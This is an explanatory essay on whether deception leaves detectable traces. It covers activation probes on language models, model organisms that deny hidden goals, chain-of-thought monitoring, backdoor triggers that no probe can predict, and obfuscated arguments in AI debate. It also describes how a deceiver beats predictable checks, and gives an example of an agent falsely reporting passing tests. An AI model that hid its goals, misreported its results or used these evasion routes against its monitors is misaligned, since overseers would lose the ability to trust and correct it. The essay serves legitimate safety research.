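# Does deception always leave detectable traces in a capable system?

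## What does it mean for deception to leave a trace?

Deception is causing a false belief in someone, on purpose or in pursuit of a goal. People who try to detect it in witnesses, forged photographs or AI systems often assume that a falsehood takes more work to produce than the truth, and that the extra work leaves a trace. The everyday version of this assumption is that liars leak cues of their insincerity. Graham, in *Deception detection research*, calls this a folk theory and reports that communication research has refuted it. At least four technical fields still use more careful versions of the assumption.

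Researchers who build lie detectors for large language models look for signs of lying in the numbers a model computes internally. Steganalysis looks for hidden messages by testing whether an innocent-looking text, image or recording departs from the usual statistics of its kind. Work on eliciting latent knowledge tries to make an AI system report what it has worked out about the world but does not show in its answers, and some proposals rely on honest reporting being easier for the system. Examiners of forged media look for inconsistencies that the forger failed to remove, such as those in a photograph's lighting.

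Researchers differ in how much they claim. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) bases the promise of internal methods on "traces of true intent" persisting inside a model even when it manipulates its outputs. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detectors, concludes from earlier experiments that deceptive outputs leave detectable traces in both internal states and behaviour. Neither claim requires lying to take more effort than honesty, but Nyoma's *Rift* (2026) does consider effort. Nyoma found that, in several small language models, the internal states behind lies had more competing structure than those behind honest answers to the same questions. The measure rose further when Nyoma told the models to conceal their lies, which fits the idea that hiding a lie takes additional work. But the concealment prompt was also longer, and Nyoma cautions that length can raise the measure too.

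### Lies, detectors and model organisms

A lie is an assertion of something the speaker believes to be false, even if it turns out to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) takes an example from Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The prisoner believes this is false, but the comrade is there. The prisoner has therefore lied without deceiving the guards about the hiding place. A person can also deceive without asserting anything, and so without lying, for instance by packing a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief.

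It is awkward to attribute beliefs and intentions to a machine. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, cites a definition of AI deception that mentions neither the deceiver's beliefs nor its intentions. Under this definition, a system deceives when its behaviour causes false beliefs or allows them to continue, and the behaviour occurs because those false beliefs serve the system's goals. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use a practical test for belief. A system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps to predict the system's behaviour. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, set aside deceptive intent and look only for statements that a model believes to be false. They say that a model believes something if any of three conditions is met. The first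 is that the conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a program the model has just run. The second is that the model says it once the researchers remove a pressure to say the opposite. The third is that the model did well in training that required learning it.

A trace is any difference between deceptive and honest cases that a detector could use, whether in the output, in the system's internals or in its surroundings. A detector is any procedure that scores a case as deceptive or honest, such as a program or an interviewer's checklist. For neural networks, which underlie language models, much of the work on detection concerns activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as lying, from activations. The simplest probes compute a score from a weighted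 sum of the activations at one stage of the network.

To test a probe, researchers need lies that they can label with confidence, but language models seldom lie spontaneously. One option is to build a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to show a fault such as lying. Smith and colleagues argue that it is hard to establish whether a model organism believes what its trainers intended.

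### Four links that can break separately

The claim that deception always leaves a detectable trace joins four claims together:

1. A falsehood costs more to produce than the truth, in computation, planning or some other resource.
2. The extra cost changes something in the output, the internals or the surroundings.
3. A detector with the access and computing power actually available can read the change.
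4. All of this holds for every deception by a capable system, including the most skilful.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. Smith and colleagues describe a huge table of stored replies that could deceive without extra work. Fetching a false reply takes the same step as fetching a true one, and nothing inside the table would help a classifier predict further lies. They offer it only as an illustration, since a table that could hold up under open-ended questioning would need an astronomical amount of memory. Deception can also take extra work that leaves no trace where the detector looks, as when a witness works out a story the night before and recites it fluently in court. A change can also be thorough but unreadable, as when a good cipher encrypts a message so that nobody without the key can tell it from noise.

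In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) summarises the reasoning behind many probes as the claim that misaligned goals produce internal conflict, which in turn produces a detectable signal. A model that believes its harmful behaviour is good would not have this conflict.

Deception can also leave traces that don't come from the effort of lying. A questioner who knows the right answer can recognise a false one, however easily the liar produced it. Interrogators exploit stress, which makes some liars easier to catch, though Smith and colleagues note that nobody has to feel stress to lie. Lies may therefore be detectable even if lying takes little effort, so a working detector does not show that lying takes much effort.

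### What a detector can see

An observer with the least access sees only a system's outputs, such as an answer, an image or an AI agent's actions. Many language models also write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, while working towards an answer. Smith and colleagues judged in 2025 that models could hardly carry out a complicated deceptive plan without this text, and that they reliably stated their deceptive intent in it, so anyone reading it could catch them. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect written reasoning to become less useful for catching deception. Newer models can do more without it, and developers have repeatedly put training pressure on it by accident, which can make it a less faithful record.

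A developer can also examine a model's activations and its weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the network processes any input. Anyone who has the weights and an input can recompute the activations, so the weights are in principle the fuller record. They even contain information about lies the model would tell in situations that have not yet arisen. That information is hard to extract, however, while activations show the computation in the case at hand.

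Traces of deception can also exist outside the system, in documents, other witnesses' accounts and the results of an agent's own tools. If a test program reported three failures and the agent tells its user that there were none, a detector with both records can detect the contradiction. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive reports by AI agents, ties deception to what the agent observed, what it represented internally and the context in which it spoke. A detector given only the final report lacks the agent's observations and internal representations.

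An experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues shows how much access to a model's activations can matter. They compared two model organisms that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one has it and is therefore lying. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, so a reader cannot tell from the text which denial is the lie. A probe on the activations caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. The team had trained the probe on a separate collection of falsehoods, so it is unlikely to have merely learned to tell these two models apart.

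### The best accuracy any detector can reach

How well a detector can work depends on how much the evidence it receives differs between honest and deceptive cases. Suppose an honest case yields a piece of evidence x with probability H(x), and a deceptive case yields it with probability D(x). The total variation distance (TV) between H and D is the largest difference between any event's probability under H and its probability under D. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

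With equal numbers of honest and deceptive cases, the best rule is to guess whichever kind makes x more probable. The rule goes wrong when x came from the less probable kind, so each x adds half the smaller of H(x) and D(x) to the average error. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, goes through this derivation for detectors of AI-written text. The errors sum to (1 − TV)/2, and therefore

best possible accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2.

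A better classifier can approach this figure but cannot pass it, because the overlap is a property of the evidence.

Suppose one coin lands heads 50% of the time and another 55%, and someone picks one at random and tosses it. For a single toss TV is 0.05, so the best possible accuracy is 52.5%, which comes from guessing the biased coin on heads and the fair coin on tails. Over a thousand tosses, the fair coin averages 500 heads and the biased coin 550, each with a standard deviation of about 16. Guessing the biased coin if there are more than 525 heads, and the fair coin otherwise, is correct about 94% of the time.

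*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that if two distributions differ at all, the TV between collections of independent samples approaches 1 as the collections grow. It puts the number of samples needed for reliable detection on the order of 1/δ², where δ is the TV for one sample. For the coins, that is 400 tosses, which allow an accuracy of about 84%. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that this result assumes the detector knows both distributions and has many independent samples from the same source. If a system lies once after a long honest record, the detector has something closer to a single sample.

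Wider access can help a detector in the same way as more coin tosses. Adding evidence never lowers the best achievable accuracy and may raise it, and a detector that can ask follow-up questions has some control over the evidence it gets. Schnell also stresses that no single distribution covers all human writing or all AI writing, so a detector for general use has to work across many pairs of distributions, rather than the single pair in the coin example. The same is true of honesty and deception. Whether every deception leaves a detectable trace depends on the smallest TV that a capable deceiver can achieve, and the TV for typical lies may be a poor estimate of it.

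Most detectors score each message and flag those that score above a threshold the user chooses. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest messages. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector scores a random deceptive case above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. On the matched denials, the probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues reached 0.995. TV also limits the AUROC. Chakraborty and colleagues cite a ceiling of 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, so evidence with a TV of 0.1 allows an AUROC of at most about 0.6.

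### Differences that no feasible detector can find

The accuracy formula describes an ideal detector with unlimited computing power. Honest and deceptive cases are statistically indistinguishable when the TV between their distributions is at or very near zero, so that even this detector cannot tell them apart. They are computationally indistinguishable when their distributions differ but no detector can separate them in feasible time.

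The standard example of the computational kind is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random key into a long string that looks random. With a 128-bit key, it can produce at most 2^128 different strings. There are 2^1000 strings of a thousand bits, so a truly random one is almost certain to be one the generator can't produce. TV is therefore almost exactly 1, and the formula allows almost perfect accuracy, which a detector could reach by trying every key to see whether any yields the string. On existing computers that would take far longer than the age of the universe, and cryptographers believe that good generators have no practical shortcut. For this reason, Goldreich (2012), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, treats such randomness as relative to the observer and not as a property of the object.

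Traces of deception can depend on the observer in the same way, so access and computing power are partly interchangeable. Haralambiev argues that if the condition that triggers a model's bad behaviour is as complex as a pseudorandom function, no feasible probe can predict when the behaviour will occur. Standard cryptographic assumptions imply that an outsider who sees only the model's inputs can't make this prediction. But the model must compute whether the trigger condition holds before acting on it, so the result is somewhere in its activations, and a probe at the right place could read it unless the network also disguised it.

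### Why rarity matters

Honest and deceptive cases are unlikely to be equally common in practice, although equal numbers are convenient for a formula. Suppose that 1 message in 1,000 is a lie, and that a detector catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest messages. Among 100,000 messages, the detector flags 95 of the 100 lies and 4,995 of the 99,900 honest messages. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are correct. Schnell applies the same error rates to AI-written essays. If AI writes 1 essay in 100, about 16% of the alarms are correct, and if it writes half of them, 95% of the alarms are correct.

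According to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the number of mistakes in human lie detection depends on the test's accuracy, its threshold, and the base rate, meaning how common deception is among the people tested. The report estimates that if at most 1 person in 1,000 is a major security risk, the polygraph would wrongly flag at least hundreds of honest people for each spy or terrorist it correctly flags.

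Such a detector can still be useful as a filter. In the example with 100,000 messages, it leaves an investigator about 5,000 to check, including 95 of the 100 lies. Acting on the alarms without checking them requires far lower error rates. For half of the alarms to be right, a detector that catches 95% of lies can wrongly flag only about 1 honest message in 1,000. The 3% that Hollinsworth and colleagues report for the matched denials is about thirty times higher. A high AUROC gives little assurance that a detector meets this standard, because it averages over all thresholds. Suppose a detector gives its highest scores to 1% of honest messages and ranks every lie just below them. Its AUROC is 0.99, but at a threshold strict enough to flag only 1 honest message in 1,000, it catches no lies.

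## Why might a falsehood cost more than the truth?

How much deceptive cases differ from honest ones depends partly on what it takes to make a falsehood pass for the truth. Arguments that deceiving takes more than being honest come from wartime intelligence, economics, biology, essays on rationality and, since 2018, research on AI systems that debate each other. Depending on the argument, "cost" can mean the effort of inventing a story, the risk of exposure, the resources needed for a convincing imitation or the difficulty of defending a false claim against an opponent.

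### Facts are linked to other facts

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a well-known version of the argument in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008). Someone shows a geologist a pebble and says it came from a beach at Half Moon Bay. The geologist may see at once that this is false, because the pebble is the wrong kind of rock or has too little wear. The speaker knows little geology, so they cannot tell which features of the pebble might expose the lie.

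Events affect other events, so a false statement about one fact tends to conflict with true statements about others. To protect the first lie, the speaker may have to tell more. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, someone falsely explains an absence as a business trip. When asked what the trip was about, the liar mentions confidential negotiations with a major client. The listener is impressed and offers to call the liar's boss to say thank you, so the liar has to add that the boss is out of the office. Each answer is another claim someone could check. A person who really took the trip only has to remember it, and their answers agree because they all describe the same events.

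The argument is that a liar must do extra work to figure out what else would be true if the lie were true, and may still overlook some linked fact. Yudkowsky points to rapists whom courts convicted years later, on evidence the rapists had not realised they could leave. Whether the extra work shows as mental effort in human liars is a matter for experiment. In the outside world, that work removes traces rather than creating them, so a careless liar who makes no effort leaves more contradictions than a careful one.

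Yudkowsky also acknowledges that only some links between facts are strong enough to detect. The gravity of a penny on Earth accelerates the Moon by about 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared, so in principle the Moon responds to everything that happens to the penny. But no astronomer could tell from the Moon whether the penny had landed heads or tails, because heat and quantum effects swamp the difference. Yudkowsky accepts that many lies are never uncovered, and concludes only that lying carries more unknown risk than liars suppose, and more than honesty or silence.

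A lie can also have the same visible consequences as the truth. In a later essay, *Dark Side Epistemology*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who takes a pebble from a driveway and tells a geologist that it came from a beach. A real geologist had pointed out that this lie would probably succeed, since most driveway pebbles do come from beaches. Liars can arrange such coincidences deliberately. For example, someone can describe a real business trip from last month and change only the date. The client, the hotel and the bad weather then fit together as they would in an honest account, and the liar has to worry only about facts that depend on the date.

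Readers who commented on *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* also objected that people seldom check what they hear, so even blatant lies often work. One commenter considered an AI system that has changed its own goals and now intends to do something terrible, but says that it does not. Until the system acts, the commenter saw no way for outsiders to expose the lie through its links to other facts, short of a lie detector or access to the system's source code. A private intention may have almost no links to anything outside the system that holds it, unlike a person's whereabouts last Tuesday, which can be checked against tickets, colleagues and cameras.

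Contradictions are also evidence that a statement is false, which is different from evidence that the speaker is lying. *A framework for quashing deflection and plausibility mirages*, an essay on dealing with evasive clients, claims that there is always a gap between lies and reality, and recommends testing each competing account against all the known facts. A reader of *How to corner liars*, which sets out the same method, objected that an innocent person who doesn't know what happened can only guess at explanations. Several guesses may be wrong before one fits. A guilty person who improvises excuses produces much the same record.

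### Imitating every channel

Intelligence officers face opponents who have planned for being checked. R. V. Jones, the physicist who built up Britain's scientific intelligence system during the Second World War, compares such a system to a head that learns about the world through sight, sound, smell and touch (*Some Lessons in Intelligence*, 1993). Its separate channels include spies, aerial photographs and intercepted radio messages. The observer tries to open as many channels as possible, and the deceiver tries to block them or to send false signals that agree with each other. An inflatable tank may look right in an aerial photograph, for instance, but a real tank regiment also sends radio messages, churns up the ground and uses fuel.

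Jones advises the observer to add channels, so that the deceiver has more to block or imitate, and to examine each channel in more depth, because a false signal may not match the sophistication of a genuine one. Jones says only that the signal may fall short, but Porter (2016), in *Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception*, quotes a stronger rule credited jointly to Jones and to Barton Whaley, a leading scholar of military deception: "Creating a deception simultaneously creates all the clues (incongruities) needed for its detection." Whaley added that every deception creates at least two incongruities, one in what the deceiver hides and one in what the deceiver shows in its place. With the inflatable tanks, the first is that the real regiment is somewhere other than where it claims to be, and the second is that the tanks on display are made of rubber.

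Under the rule, the clues exist, but there is no guarantee that anyone will find them. Whaley's own historical research suggests that victims usually don't. Almeshekah and Spafford (2014), in *Planning and Integrating Deception into Computer Security Defenses*, quote Whaley's book *Stratagem* as finding that deceivers almost always succeed, however skilled their victims are at deception. Stech and Elsaesser, in *Midway Revisited*, likewise note that there are many historical accounts of military deception but few of people detecting it.

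Proportions from older historical collections may be unreliable, however. In a random sample of 40 battles, Skeffington's *Military Deception in Focus* found deception in 30% to 53% of the operations, where earlier estimates had put it above 80%. Skeffington measured how often commanders used deception, not how often it worked. Historians also cannot count deceptions that nobody discovered. If such cases exist, the record makes deception look easier to detect, at least in hindsight, than it is.

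Jones's wartime experience shows that extra channels do not automatically settle a question, because an analyst with the wrong expectations can find the truth incongruous. In 1943 the British had established that Germany was developing the V-1 flying bomb, but the American chiefs of staff suspected that the evidence was a German deception meant to divert effort from the landings in Normandy. They sent the mathematician H. P. Robertson to examine the British work in detail, and the full evidence convinced him within an hour. In another case, British experts on chemical weapons dismissed true reports that Germany had nerve gas, probably because the substances were new to them.

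Porter's main objection is that the Jones–Whaley rule grew out of a physical world in which imitation uses up materials. A decoy aircraft has to be built and moved into place, whereas its equivalent on a computer network takes only some typing. Intruders can delete or alter the logs that record their actions, run malicious software in memory without saving it to disk, and plant evidence that points to someone else. Porter argues that investigators of such attacks usually recover records of actions, such as the deletion of a file, rather than anything like a fingerprint. Those actions could be innocent or hostile depending on the context.

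Porter observes that attackers may not have to conceal a clue if everyone knows it would be easy to fake. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, for example, a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace claimed responsibility, and the FBI attributed the attack to North Korea. Some technical evidence pointed to North Korean networks, but many experts remained sceptical because someone trying to frame North Korea could have planted it.

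Porter still thinks that some deceptions can be detected by signs that are harder to disguise. APT29, a hacking group backed by Russia, often used techniques that any individual hacker could use, but its speed, its quick recovery after defenders removed it and its careful choice of targets required a large organisation. This is a version of the argument from cost, but the effort goes into the operation behind the false story, and telling the story itself may take little.

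### Signals that cost more to fake

Economists and biologists study when a receiver can trust a signal from a sender who would gain by faking it. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered employers who cannot observe how productive their applicants are. In a simplified version of his model, employers pay 2 to anyone with a certain certificate and 1 to anyone without it. Studying for the certificate teaches nothing useful, and the effort is equivalent to losing 0.75 in pay for an able applicant and 1.5 for a less able one. Since the certificate raises pay by 1, only able applicants gain by getting it. The certificate is therefore an honest signal of ability, even though anyone is allowed to obtain it.

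In *Mate Selection*, Zahavi (1975) proposed a similar explanation for extravagant traits in animals. Only a strong peacock can survive the burden of a long tail, so the tail is good evidence of strength. Biologists call this the handicap principle. Many doubted it until Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, produced a mathematical model in which it works. The model requires the trait to burden a weak animal more than a strong one.

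Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and Conflict in Animal Signals and Human Language*, showed that signals can be honest without any loss to the sender, even when sender and receiver have conflicting interests. They constructed such signalling in two standard models, one of them Grafen's. The senders stay honest because they would be worse off if they signalled dishonestly. Suppose that a patch of dark feathers marks a good fighter. The pigment takes almost no resources to produce, but a weak bird with a large patch would attract fights that it would lose. Human speech can work in the same way, since talking takes little effort but people may punish those they catch lying.

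This correction weakens the link between cost and detection. If the whole cost of lying is the penalty, the lie itself may be as easy to produce as the truth. The penalty also depends on someone finding out, so it can explain why people in a society with good lie detection are mostly honest, but it can't explain why their lies would be detectable.

According to the theory, whether a fake is worth making also depends on the gain. A forged document that takes a month to make may be worth the effort for a large fraud but not for a small one. Fakes can become common when they are easy to produce and risky to check. Harmless hoverflies, for example, have stripes like those of wasps, and birds that have learned to avoid wasps often leave them alone. A bird could check by eating one, but it would be hurt if the insect were a wasp. Signals can also lose their value when technology makes them easier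 to produce. A fluent, well-organised letter was once some evidence that its writer had taken trouble over it, but a language model can now write one in seconds.

### Lying and refuting in an AI debate

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems give competing answers to a question, then take turns criticising each other in short statements. A human judge decides which was more truthful and useful, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on a conjecture that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Because the conjecture compares a liar with an opponent, it could hold even if lying and telling the truth took the same effort for a system that nobody challenged.

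A falsehood may be harder to defend than the truth in a debate because the liar has to defend a whole argument, while the opponent has to find only one flaw. Suppose each claim in an argument rests on two smaller claims, each of those on two more, and so on for 20 levels. The argument then has about a million basic claims at the bottom, far too many for a judge to examine. But the opponent can pick a false claim at each level and ask the liar to defend it. After 20 steps they reach a single basic claim, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues used a result from complexity theory to show that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle a much larger class of questions this way than by checking a single debater's argument.

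"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued over which digit an image showed by revealing a few of its pixels to a third program, which acted as the judge. The judge identified digits more accurately from the pixels the debaters chose than from random ones. The debaters could only choose which real pixels to show, so the experiment did not test lies that require fabricated evidence.

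Under perfect play, the opponent knows which of the two supporting claims is false at each level, but real debaters may be unable to work that out. Barnes and Christiano (2020) called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate Update*. A dishonest debater presents a long argument for a false conclusion. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a flaw. But the honest debater cannot find the flaw, and the dishonest debater doesn't know where it is either.

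Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the product of two secret prime numbers, each about 300 digits long, is itself prime. A quick test shows that it is not, but nobody has published a feasible way to find the factors of a well-chosen product of this size on existing computers. The dishonest debater argues that the product has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater has to guess which, and must guess again each time the dishonest debater halves the range. Reaching a single number that the judge can test by division takes about 1,000 halvings. If every guess has an even chance of being right, the honest debater has about 1 chance in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of ending at the factor. The judge could resolve this dispute by running the quick test, but debate is meant for questions where the judge has no such shortcut.

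Cross-examination does not help, because the dishonest debater does not know where the flaw is and so cannot reveal it. The debater may even sincerely think each step is probably true, in which case the only lie is the conclusion. The judge also cannot reject every long argument in which neither side can point to an error, because many true conclusions need long arguments too. The conjecture fails for arguments of this kind because they are easy to build but neither debater can refute them.

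*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules of debate to deal with this. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true, and does not have to say which is false. The prover then chooses one and argues that its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach something the judge can check.

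By assigning probabilities, an estimator can cast serious doubt on a conclusion without finding the flaw in the argument for it. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must be true, and one false step that nobody can find. The estimator gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true. The prover cannot show that any particular estimate is wrong, because it does not know which step is false. If we treat the steps as independent for simplicity, the chance that all of them are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

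However, an honest prover's true conclusion will also look doubtful if its argument has 1,000 steps that must all be true, because tiny doubts about each step add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need a condition they call stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not make much difference to the conclusion. An argument with several separate lines of evidence, any one of which would nearly be enough, is more likely to meet this condition than a long chain of steps. They prove that, under stability assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

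That result is weaker than the 2018 conjecture. The theorem shows that honesty can keep up with dishonesty with comparable effort, not that lying takes more effort. It also leaves open how many of the true answers people will want from AI systems have stable arguments that the systems can find.

### What a liar has to match

Suppose a cover story contradicts 1 of the 20 facts an investigator could check, and the investigator has time to check only 10. If the investigator chooses them at random, they include the contradicted fact half the time. Honest stories always pass and half of the false ones fail, so the total variation distance is 0.5 and the best possible accuracy is 75%. But a liar who knows in advance which 10 facts will be checked can put the contradiction among the other 10 and never be caught. The distance is then 0, and the investigator can do no better than guess, even though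 the story still contradicts 1 of the 20 facts.

In the same example, linked facts become a serious danger to a liar when the story contains more than one contradiction or is checked more than once. If the story contradicts 2 of the 20 facts, a random check of 10 exposes it about 76% of the time, and 3 contradictions raise that to about 89%. A story with one contradiction has only about a 3% chance of surviving five checks, each with a fresh random selection of 10 facts. Consistency checks on trained reporters rely on the same effect. These figures assume that the liar can't predict the checks or repair the story between them.

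Honest mistakes make detection harder. If truthful witnesses get each fact wrong 5% of the time, about 40% of them will fail at least one of 10 checks. A liar who makes the same mistakes and also has the one contradiction will fail about 70% of the time. The best possible accuracy falls from 75% to 65%, even with an unpredictable investigator.

Keeping the checks secret is therefore valuable. Jones warns against telling sources too much about what is already known, partly because the briefing may leak to the enemy and partly because the sources may unconsciously shape later reports to fit it. Checks that don't exist yet are the hardest to predict. Someone who committed a crime before genetic testing had no reason to worry about leaving DNA, yet investigators could test stored samples decades later. In this respect, deceiving people for thirty years is much harder than deceiving them for a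 week.

Liars can also prepare much of a deception in advance. Almeshekah and Spafford describe advice from Michael Handel, a scholar of military deception, on using the truth to prepare a target. The deceiver supplies accurate information of little value, confirms things the target already knows, and passes on important facts after they stop being useful. By the time the lie arrives, the target has good reason to trust the source. This preparation can take a lot of effort, and a detector that monitored it might flag something odd, but one that examines only the final message has just another statement from a source with an excellent record.

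A computer can repeat a prepared deception with almost no computation. Almeshekah and Spafford distinguish a naive deceptive system, which gives intruders a special false reply, from an intelligent one. The naive system might offer every unauthorised visitor the same decoy network port, which an intruder who knew of the trick would recognise. The intelligent system replies to an unauthorised request exactly as it would to a permitted one, and then monitors what the intruder does. The monitoring is extra work, but the intruder cannot see it.

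A skilled deceiver needs less effort to make a lie pass the checks, because they waste less of it on details that nobody will examine. Heuer (1981), on strategic deception, argues that knowing how the target's analysts and decision makers think improves the chances of deceiving them. The same knowledge can help the analysts, and Heuer recommends that they design their methods around the known limits of their own thinking. A more capable liar is therefore harder to catch only if the people checking do not improve as quickly.

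Deceivers can also remove the difference between deceptive and honest cases by changing the honest ones. Network defenders set up decoy systems called honeypots to attract intruders, and intruders have developed ways to recognise them. Almeshekah and Spafford describe work by Rowe and colleagues, who made critical systems look like honeypots so that attackers would avoid them. An intruder can therefore correctly recognise the signs of a decoy on a system that is real.

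## Do people show signs of extra effort when they lie?

Psychologists look for signs of extra effort by comparing people's lies with their truthful answers. People reliably take longer to lie than to tell the truth in computer tasks that time each answer in milliseconds. The delay nearly disappears in ordinary conversation, and people who judge whether someone is lying do only slightly better than chance.

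### What a liar has to do

*Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* (Walczyk, Igou and colleagues, 2013) describes the mental steps that, on the cognitive account of deception, lying usually involves and honesty doesn't. Suppose an employee spent Friday afternoon at an interview for another job, and their manager asks where they were. The question brings the interview to mind, usually automatically. The employee decides to lie and holds back the true answer, which competes with whatever they say instead. They then make up a reply that is plausible and fits what the manager already knows. Liars often save effort by changing the truth only slightly, for instance by calling the interview a dental appointment.

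While speaking, the employee also watches the manager for signs of doubt and tries to look relaxed. *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) adds that liars have to keep the truth in mind to avoid contradicting themselves, but must not let it slip. It cites an experiment in which people moved a game controller towards true or false answers on a screen. When they lied, their arms first drifted towards the true answer. Researchers still disagree about whether liars actively suppress the true answer.

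This account applies best to lies that people make up on the spot. Walczyk and colleagues point out that someone who has rehearsed a lie only has to remember to tell it and recall the words, which takes less effort than inventing it. Someone who has come to believe the falsehood doesn't have to hold back the truth. Some honest answers also take more thought than a lie. Someone who dislikes a present can say "I love it" at once, but may need time to think of a reply that is both kind and true.

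### A delay of about a tenth of a second

Suchotzki and colleagues combined 114 studies that used computers to measure the reaction times of 3,307 participants in total. In one common task, participants answer each question truthfully or lie depending on its colour, so researchers can compare true and false answers to the same questions. Among the studies that reported average times, lies took 115 milliseconds longer than truths.

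To compare the studies, the team used a measure called d. It is the average extra time people take to lie rather than tell the truth, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much that extra time varies from person to person. If lying slows people by 115 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 110 milliseconds, d is about 1.05. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. The average d was 1.26, which fell to 1.05 after a correction for weak results that researchers may have left unpublished. If the differences between people follow a bell curve, a d of 1.05 means that about 85% of people are slower on average when they lie.

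This large effect comes from comparing each person's lies with their own truths. Some people answer quickly and others slowly, whether or not they are lying, and in most of these tasks a person's times for lies and truths were closely correlated (about 0.88). If a detector has only a stranger's average time, with no record of how fast that person tells the truth, d is only about 0.5, which allows an accuracy of about 60%. Even that requires averaging over many answers, since Suchotzki and colleagues included only studies with at least 20 lies and 20 truths per person.

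No study in their main analysis found that people were significantly slower to tell the truth than to lie. They did exclude one extreme result in that direction, because answering truthfully required a button that participants rarely pressed.

The delay was smaller, though still large, when researchers urged participants to lie as convincingly as possible. Motivated participants may concentrate harder on lying, or they may deliberately slow down their truthful answers. In 17 further studies, researchers told participants how the test worked or how to beat it, and the average delay (d = 0.13) was too small to distinguish from zero. Nine of the 17 used a test that may be easier to beat than others, because it puts lies and truths in separate blocks and lets participants slow down for a whole block instead of adjusting each answer.

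### When people choose to lie

In nearly all of these studies, researchers told participants when to lie. In *Memory‐Based Deception Detection*, Geven, Ben‐Shakhar and colleagues (2018) tested whether the delay also appears in people who choose to cheat. They gave students a trivia quiz with a reward for answering all ten questions correctly. Two of the questions were so hard that almost nobody could answer them without looking them up (for example, who coined the word "dinosaur"). They told some students to cheat and gave others only the opportunity.

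The students then saw the correct answers mixed with plausible wrong ones, and had to deny recognising any of them. The 142 students who had chosen to cheat were slower to deny recognising the answers they had looked up, and so were the 107 who had been told to cheat. The delay therefore does not depend on being told to cheat. But the researchers told everyone to conceal their knowledge during the test, so the lying itself was not the students' choice.

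For people who stand to gain, lying may even be the more intuitive choice. Köbis and colleagues (2019), in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, combined 73 experiments in which 12,711 participants could profit by lying. The experimenters pushed some participants to rely on intuition, for example by giving them little time or a long number to memorise. This pressure raised the odds of lying by 46% when the lie harmed only an abstract victim, such as the research budget, but had no clear effect when it harmed a particular person, such as another participant. The difference between the two cases is uncertain because only 16 of the samples involved a particular victim and it fell just short of statistical significance.

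These results are compatible with the delays in the computer tasks, because deciding to lie and producing the lie are separate steps. Someone tempted by easy money may decide to lie at once and still need an extra tenth of a second to give the false answer. But in everyday life a listener hears only the total delay, which may be longer for an honest person who struggles with temptation than for a liar who has no doubts.

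### Judging lies in conversation

Pauses in conversation vary for many reasons, so a delay of a tenth of a second is easy to miss. According to Suchotzki and colleagues, an earlier review of interview studies found almost no difference in how long liars and truth-tellers took to start answering (d = 0.02). Someone using that cue alone could detect lies with an accuracy of about 50.4%. They blame poor measurement, since the older studies often used stopwatches and collected few answers from each person. They also note that nobody had told the speakers to answer quickly. But a police officer or a suspicious friend works under similar conditions. In a survey of experts described in BBC Science Focus' *How to actually catch a liar*, some said that liars take longer to answer, some said they take less time and others saw no difference.

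When researchers control the timing, people take longer to begin a spoken lie than a truthful answer. In *Reaction Time as an Actual and a Perceived Cue to Deception*, Brennan and Hutchison (2025) asked students questions such as "What is your dream car?" and told them to answer as quickly as possible. The students took longer to begin their lies. They had no chance to prepare, and the cognitive account predicts the largest difference under that condition.

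*Cues to deception* (DePaulo and colleagues, 2003), a review of interviews, combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible signs of lying. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming and more tense, and told less convincing stories with fewer ordinary imperfections. Many other behaviours had little or no link to lying. The signs were stronger when people were motivated to succeed, but in the computer tasks, motivation reduced the extra time people took to lie. Trying harder may therefore weaken some signs of lying and strengthen others.

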